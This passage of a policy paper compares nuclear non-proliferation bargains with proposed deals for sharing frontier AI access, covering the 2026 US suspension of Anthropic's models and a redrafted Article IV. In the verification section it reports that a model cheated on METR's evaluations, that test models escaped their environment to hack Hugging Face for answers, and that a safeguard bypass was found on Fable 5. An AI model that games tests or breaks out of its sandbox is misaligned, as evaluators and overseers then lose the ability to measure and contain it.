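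In July 2025 President Trump also ordered an export programme that offers foreign buyers packages of American chips, models and applications. Sellers must comply with export controls, but buyers do not have to make any promise comparable to the treaty's renunciation of nuclear weapons. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that such exports could encourage restraint without a formal promise. It advised the government to support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning their own computing power on the scale needed to build leading models. Nuclear fuel guarantees followed the same reasoning, but had little success with governments whose supply had already been cut off.

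### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition that aims to compete with China on the supply chains behind AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* lists six initial partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar joined in January 2026, within 48 hours of Israel formally joining, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. Howell listed fourteen members by the end of May, and the European Union and several European governments signed in June.

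It asks members to restrict third parties but leaves them free to develop any AI they like. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that the United States wants members to coordinate export controls and the screening of foreign investment, which would keep technology from China. In nuclear terms, this is closer to joining the suppliers' group, which controls exports, than to signing the treaty and accepting limits on one's own weapons development.

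The same analysis notes that Washington has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. Pablo Chavez, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, told CEPA that this "reads as selective accommodation". China's exemption for its sales to Pakistan had a similar effect on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since members that had refused to sell watched another member profit by selling. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht doubts that the United States has the standing to hold the coalition together, because the Roman peace the coalition is named after rested on a reputation that America now has much less of.

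Membership has also cost little so far. The British Foreign Office told Parliament that it had signed the declaration but made no financial contribution. In return, the larger members were likely to gain a place in American supply chains and goodwill in Washington. Events in June 2026 tested that goodwill.

### The closing of the strongest models

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. According to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Mythos is particularly good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and Anthropic limited access largely to financial institutions, big technology companies and cloud providers. Anthropic planned to admit 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries through the Project Glasswing programme.

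In mid-June the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models, as Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. The ban applied to allies too. It shut out Australia's security agencies and Australian citizens working on AI in the United States, although Australia belongs to Pax Silica and to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

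American organisations evidently lost access to Mythos as well, because the government soon restored it for some of them. On 26 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that the release covered more than 100 companies and institutions. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) gives safety as the reason for the original block.

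Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Washington lifted the export controls on 30 June but kept the power to reimpose them. HeadTopics, repeating an Australian news story, says the government relaxed the ban only partly, after a couple of months. The accounts may describe different things, since lifting the controls did not require Anthropic to give any particular foreign user access.

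Axios describes the result as an ad hoc licensing regime, which makes it hard for a country to earn access. Buyers of enrichment technology have had a list of criteria to meet since 2011, however unwelcome, but an allied government that wanted Mythos in June 2026 had no agreed conditions to satisfy. The order also shows that a company can keep its offer only if its government consents. In an essay that month, Amodei had asked for a power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

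The suspension broke no treaty, because Anthropic's plan to admit more countries was an announcement, not an agreement between governments. Pax Silica's members also have no clear complaint under its declaration, which concerns supply chains, but they have reason to doubt that cooperating on chips will get them access to models.

### What middle powers sought

Li (2026) reports in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* that by June the G7 countries had moved from arguing about safety pledges to arguing about who could use the most powerful AI systems, on what conditions, and whether a government could switch them off.

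Britain has no major AI developer, but its AI Security Institute tests models from other countries. Developers give the institute access before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it finished a review. If Anthropic's agreement with the institute covered Mythos 5.1, the company did not provide the early access it had promised, though the White House request, if the reports are right, left it little choice.

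In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan was confident about future access but added that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain gives expertise in return for access and forgoes nothing. Its access can be withdrawn, much as an inspected state can send IAEA inspectors home.

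In July, the European Union was negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and in the meantime had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. It ruled out in advance any concessions on its AI laws in exchange. "Our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation," a Commission spokesman told Axios. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help design the controls instead of having them imposed, much as Malaysia and Cameroon had asked of the nuclear suppliers. The Emirates already had a chip deal by then, but it had not settled the question of access to models.

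Japan and South Korea have more to bargain with. O'Keefe lists both among the countries that supply key inputs for advanced chips, and South Korea's Samsung is one of the few firms that can compete in making those chips. Both countries joined Pax Silica at the start, so Washington has their cooperation on supply chains. Neither got an exemption when the ban came in June. South Korea also waited decades before similar leverage changed Washington's position on enrichment.

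Australia hopes to offer land and electricity, and Anthropic is considering the country as a second location for the data centres that train its models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said in November that Australia and other Five Eyes partners should get priority access to the best American tools and that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from them. She has no power to grant that access, but her party won both chambers of Congress that month.

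Canada was not among the early members of Pax Silica that CEPA examined, and CEPA described it as a target of Washington's ire. In one Canadian response, A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where possible, and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from that decision. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains the limits of this approach. Private AI investment in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. No group of middle powers can match that, so Brookings advises them to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and security matter more than cost.

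A middle power that cannot build a frontier model has little to renounce. Several of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states could have built a bomb within ten years, so their restraint had bargaining value. Today, middle powers that control part of the chip supply can withhold something AI suppliers want, but most others can offer only cooperation.

### Terms compared

| Proposal or arrangement | What recipients get | What they accept or forgo | Who checks | Default, and position in late 2026 |
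|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition, 2024 | AI's benefits | Support for the coalition; adversaries stop competing | The coalition | No remedy for recipients; proposal only |
| Chips for Peace, 2024 | Model access, computing power, training or cash | Common safety rules and export controls | International experts, other members, intelligence services | Expulsion and loss of hardware and software; proposal only |
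| Dennis and colleagues, 2025 | Resources, access or money | Participation in safety agreements | Monitoring, in a form still to be agreed | Warn that suppliers may renege; proposal only |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Monitored models; for a rival, perhaps shared control | Action against proliferation; a rival halts risky work | International body, other parties | Escrow, sanctions or a resumed programme; proposal only |
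| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | Unspecified "potential benefits" | A limit on computing power for advanced AI | Parties report violations | Sharing has no amount or deadline; draft only |
| American chip rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips, up to a limit | Export controls and security aligned with Washington's | US government | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Gulf chip deals, 2025 | Advanced chips | Security rules, reporting, no diversion | US government | Sales authorised in November 2025 |
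| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | A place in American supply chains | Coordinated export controls and investment screening | Each government | Has grown to include the EU; did not protect members from the June 2026 ban |
| Mythos, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Selection by Anthropic and the US government | Anthropic and the US government | Foreigners cut off in June; controls lifted on 30 June, but Washington can reimpose them |
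| British model testing | Early access for the AI Security Institute | Nothing; Britain supplies testing | Voluntary agreements with developers | No access to Mythos 5.1 in September; testing of other new models confirmed in October |

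## Where the comparison between nuclear technology and AI holds and fails

Proposals to copy the treaty's exchange for AI assume that AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that matter to a deal. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that most do not depend on a close resemblance, because they use the nuclear case as a source of concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious schemes that governments once took seriously. Copying a treaty clause requires a much closer match.

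### Separating safe uses from dangerous ones

Nuclear suppliers could sell a power reactor and refuse to sell the plants that make weapons material. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that this made non-proliferation much easier. A country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, which they say have no peaceful purpose. They see no comparable line in AI, since a model that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

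The line between civilian and military nuclear technology was less clear than comparisons with AI suggest, since Japan has reprocessed spent fuel for its civilian industry and enrichment plants can produce material for either reactors or weapons. But suppliers could rely on a physical measurement, because inspectors can test how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models shows how much harder it is to draw such a line for AI. The US government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model related to the restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, however, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends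 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports of a more serious bypass that gave users the model's full hacking abilities. On either account, finding a flaw is the first step both to repairing it and to exploiting it.

AI suppliers can distinguish between users more easily than between uses. The Commerce Department first eased the June ban for a particular group of users, American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A deal on AI therefore needs to specify who qualifies for access and what evidence a supplier must have before disqualifying someone, which would settle much more than a list of peaceful uses.

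### Taking access back

| What the supplier shares | How it can withdraw access | How soon the recipient feels it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Refuses the next shipment | At the next refuelling, within a year or two | The reactor and its spent fuel |
| A hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers | Blocks the account | Within hours | Nothing |
| Chips | Refuses new sales, or restricts how the buyer uses old ones | Gradually, as the chips age | The hardware |
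| Open weights | Cannot withdraw them | Never | The model |

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was removing both models. It could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it cut off all its customers. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had gained access to Mythos 5 only ten days earlier. The paper says access returned on 1 July, although the EU was still negotiating over Mythos that month. By contrast, when India lost its American fuel for Tarapur, the station kept running and India had time to turn to France.

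European users could hardly have foreseen the legal basis for the order, which was that the Commerce Department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

The United States has also extended its controls to chips that are already abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts renting to such companies may need American authorisation even for chips already installed. The Commerce Department's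 export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule stops companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on chip sales. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities. The Emirates had made its chip deal with Washington eighteen months earlier. Nuclear buyers also had suppliers add conditions after an agreement.

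Open weights protect a recipient completely from being cut off, but the supplier loses all control over them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Most suppliers prefer hosted access, which gives them more control over recipients than nuclear suppliers ever had through reactor fuel. A recipient that relies on hosted access needs notice before a cut-off and a fallback.

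### Checking that each side keeps its promise

The IAEA checks states' restraint mainly by counting nuclear material. States declare what they hold, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements, using seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They use fixed "significant quantities", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, points out that an equivalent quantity of computing power would keep changing, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

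Inspectors could test AI models directly, but a model can distort its own test. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported that an OpenAI model had cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure its abilities, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. The next month, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because plutonium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that unless an "IAEA for AI" solves this problem, it would copy the institution "without its epistemic foundation", meaning the reliable measurements that make the IAEA's findings credible.

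Counting chips and inspecting large data centres is a better place to start. Nuclear inspection also began modestly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the treaty and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with technical inspections. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that states and supplier groups, not the IAEA, apply export controls. An AI inspectorate could likewise report a secret training run, but only governments could stop the supply of chips.

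In an AI deal, sharing would be easier to check than restraint, whereas under the Non-Proliferation Treaty restraint is easier to check. A company already measures each customer's use of a hosted model to charge for it, and a customer knows at once when access stops. Negotiators could therefore quantify the duty to share, which Article IV does not do, but they would have to accept cruder limits on what recipients build.

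### Suppliers and the models that catch up with them

A buyer that lost one nuclear supplier could sometimes find another, as India and Pakistan did. Few companies build frontier AI models, and most of those companies are American. But other developers publish the weights of models that are nearly as good, usually within months of the frontier models' release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between open and proprietary models by finding the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lag may be longer.

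Open models are further behind in hacking, the skill that led Washington to act in June. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on an index from the research group Epoch AI. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) count about five months from the company's announcement of its restricted Mythos Preview to an open model with similar abilities.

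Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months, because the United States is restricting rented chips and American companies are making it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers. This forecast is based on a few weeks of news reports.

A supplier can offer a lead of roughly three to nine months over models anyone can download. This undermines the case for trading access to models one to three generations old, since a free substitute may already exist. A recipient's promise not to build a dangerous model is also less valuable when others are giving such a model away. A few months' lead is still valuable in cyber defence, because an organisation can repair its software before attackers get a comparable tool. The supplier would have to keep delivering new models for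 such a deal to stay worthwhile.

### Companies and the governments that speak for them

Under Atoms for Peace, the US government supplied reactor fuel and ran the laboratories that trained foreign engineers. Companies later sold most of the reactors, which caused problems. For example, Iran contracted with a West German company for the Bushehr reactors, but Article IV bound only the West German government.

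Most AI is privately owned. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments, and argue that this makes government restrictions much easier to evade. Events in June 2026 suggest that they underestimated what governments can do. The US government shut down two leading models within hours and, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

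A government can more easily stop a company from sharing AI than make it share. If it promised a foreign hospital access to an AI model, it would need a law or a purchase contract to oblige a company to provide it. The company might also raise its prices or retire the model the hospital relied on.

Klyman and Piliero mention a useful precedent, the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. An AI deal could apply the same rule to sharing, giving a recipient a claim against the supplier's government even if a company caused the failure to share. That government would then have a reason to write the duty to share into its contracts or licences.

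### What the benefit is worth

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. Most treaty members never built a power station. AI has many more uses than nuclear technology and spreads faster. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" when the order came.

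Most of those people had access without any promise from their governments, so in 2026 suppliers had mainly the strongest cyber models to offer in exchange for one. Their value to a recipient depends on what its enemies have. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that Europe is vulnerable without Mythos, because the same skill that finds flaws for attackers lets defenders find them first. Reactor buyers rarely face this pressure, since a neighbour's power station does not make a country's own electricity supply less safe.

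The more a country uses a foreign AI model, the more it is harmed if its access is cut off. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing about Sweden, say a mid-sized economy can either adopt foreign systems and become dependent on the states that control them, or limit their use and risk falling irreversibly behind.

One proposal is for countries without their own frontier AI models to pool their chips, electricity, data and researchers and build such models together. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands did something similar in 1970 when they agreed to develop uranium enrichment jointly. An AI partnership would have a larger gap to close. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods of training one model across several sites work at the scale of the largest models. Until such a partnership succeeds, its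 prospective members will need protection against interruptions to their access at least as much as they need more access.

### The case against nuclear models for AI

Kahn and Horowitz object to the whole approach. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because smugglers move advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Export controls can therefore delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it.

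Nuclear export controls also only bought time, as Khan's centrifuge network showed. Chips are scarce enough for controls to matter. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, notes that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Kahn and Horowitz make a strong case against a deal that asks for permanent renunciation, but a deal limited to a few years could still benefit both sides.

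Kahn and Horowitz also argue that even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance. This makes a breach of an AI-sharing deal harder to define, since no single event corresponds to a first bomb. But it also makes AI easier to trade, because a supplier can offer more or less of it and adjust the terms each year. Kahn and Horowitz concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead. A supplier with that lead would have little reason to keep its promises, so the possibility is a stronger argument against relying on a deal than against the analogy.

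They recommend international standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications, instead of a nuclear model. These are a good way to manage the safe use of a technology that everyone already has. But even with a standard for medical AI, the EU would not have known when its cybersecurity agency would get Mythos back. Standards and access deals address different problems, and governments can pursue both.

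Klyman and Piliero want governments to regulate behaviour instead of trying to contain the technology. Their examples include the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking, and the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. They argue that companies cannot take back a model after releasing it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards. This is convincing for open models, but in 2026 the models that worried governments most still ran on their owners' computers, so the owners could choose who used them. A pledge on behaviour is also hard to enforce when the victim of a cyberattack cannot prove who did it. A supplier that controls access can at least withdraw it as a penalty.

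Shared fear also helped to produce the nuclear regime. Participants in a workshop reported by FAS (2026), an American scientists' organisation, considered the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI uncertain and changing. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. If the study is right, an AI deal meant to preserve one country's lead is unlikely to attract its main rival. It could still attract smaller countries, just as smaller countries without nuclear weapons joined the treaty.

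Hatz also co-wrote a two-part series on Atoms for Peace for the blog The Next Frontier. It argues that a grand bargain on AI is difficult because AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" level and because competition gives leading countries and companies strong reasons to put speed before safety. It adds that restricting chips could deepen geopolitical divisions and even provoke an arms race. The series suggests "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue until tests show a dangerous capability that the parties defined in advance.

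The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty together despite their rivalry, so competition need not rule out an AI deal, though the two countries had many years to learn to fear each other's weapons. Nuclear thresholds, such as the IAEA's 20 per cent line for uranium, were set partly by agreement, and AI negotiators could likewise agree on a capability test, even an imperfect one. But if-then commitments depend heavily on such tests, and METR's experience in June shows that a model can defeat them. The series is right that verification is weak, but its own proposal has the same weakness.

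### Article IV rewritten for AI

The illustrative draft below replaces the vague phrases in Article IV's second paragraph, such as "fullest possible exchange", with duties an outsider could check. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation. A "supplier" is a state, named in an annex, whose companies train frontier models. A recipient is "in good standing" if it keeps the promises of restraint that the rest of the treaty would contain.

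1. Each supplier shall ensure that recipients in good standing can use every frontier model that its companies offer to outside customers. Hosted access shall begin within 90 days of the first such offer, on terms no worse than those for domestic customers.
2. Each supplier shall give recipients, free of charge, computing capacity equal to 1 per cent of what its companies used to run models in the previous year. At least half shall go to low-income countries.
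3. A recipient need meet only the conditions in force when it joined. A new condition shall bind it if it consents, or two years after a majority of suppliers and a majority of recipients approve.
4. Suppliers and recipients shall each appoint half of an expert panel, and together choose a chair from a country in neither group. The panel shall examine usage records and publish each year what every supplier owed and delivered. All parties shall pay for it through compulsory dues.
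5. In an emergency, a supplier may suspend a recipient at once, but shall give the panel its evidence within three days. Access shall resume after 14 days unless the panel upholds the suspension.
6. Each supplier shall deposit with a neutral custodian the weights of a capable model at least 12 months old, and money equal to one year's duty under paragraph 2. If a supplier fails to correct a shortfall within 90 days of the panel's finding, the custodian shall release both to the affected recipients. Those recipients may also suspend their own promises of restraint, except any ban on weapons, until delivery resumes.

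| Change | Failure in the nuclear record | Why a leading power might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline and equal terms | Article IV has no deadline, and treaty members did not get the preference promised in 1995 | It would have to share models that give it a military advantage |
| Fixed quantity | Donors help set the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, and the treaty sets none | The capacity belongs to companies, so taxpayers would have to buy it |
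| Limits on new conditions | The American law of 1978 and the suppliers' rules of 2011 added conditions after states had joined | A new danger could appear within months, and two years is too long to wait |
| Neutral panel with its own dues | Nobody inspects sharing, and suppliers keep some refusals confidential | Outsiders would see commercial and security information |
| Evidence and a time limit for suspensions | The United States and Canada interrupted fuel supplies in the 1970s | The evidence may come from secret intelligence |
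| Deposit and release from promises | Iran had no compensation when the United States left the 2015 agreement | Nobody can recall weights after their release, and a recipient might provoke a dispute to get them |

The 90-day deadline reflects how quickly open models catch up. If AISI's estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills holds, recipients would have one to four months to fix their software before attackers could download a comparable model. A leading power that wants its own defenders to go first would still have a three-month head start. The deadline would be much less useful for general abilities, where the best open model is only about three months behind.

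The June 2026 ban lasted 18 days, four more than the draft would allow without the panel's approval. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so paragraph 5 would also have required Washington to explain the concern much sooner. American officials could fairly reply that they acted on an urgent warning and restored access within three weeks. They would probably refuse to let a panel that includes foreign appointees overrule them on national security. A weaker draft could let the suspension continue but require the supplier to pay compensation whenever the panel found the evidence insufficient.

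A supplier should lose little by depositing a year-old model while open models are less than ten months behind. If that gap grew beyond a year, the deposited model would be more valuable to recipients and the supplier would have more reason to object. A recipient would also need enough chips to run the model, so the deposit would help India or Brazil more than Niger. Poorer countries would depend on the money instead.

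The fixed quantity in paragraph 2 resembles Italy's failed 1967 proposal on fissile material. Suppliers are likely to resist it, especially because it would grow automatically with their industry. Publishing what each supplier delivered would be a much smaller commitment. If suppliers accepted only the panel, recipients would get no compensation for a broken promise, but they would have an agreed record of it, something they have never had under Article IV.
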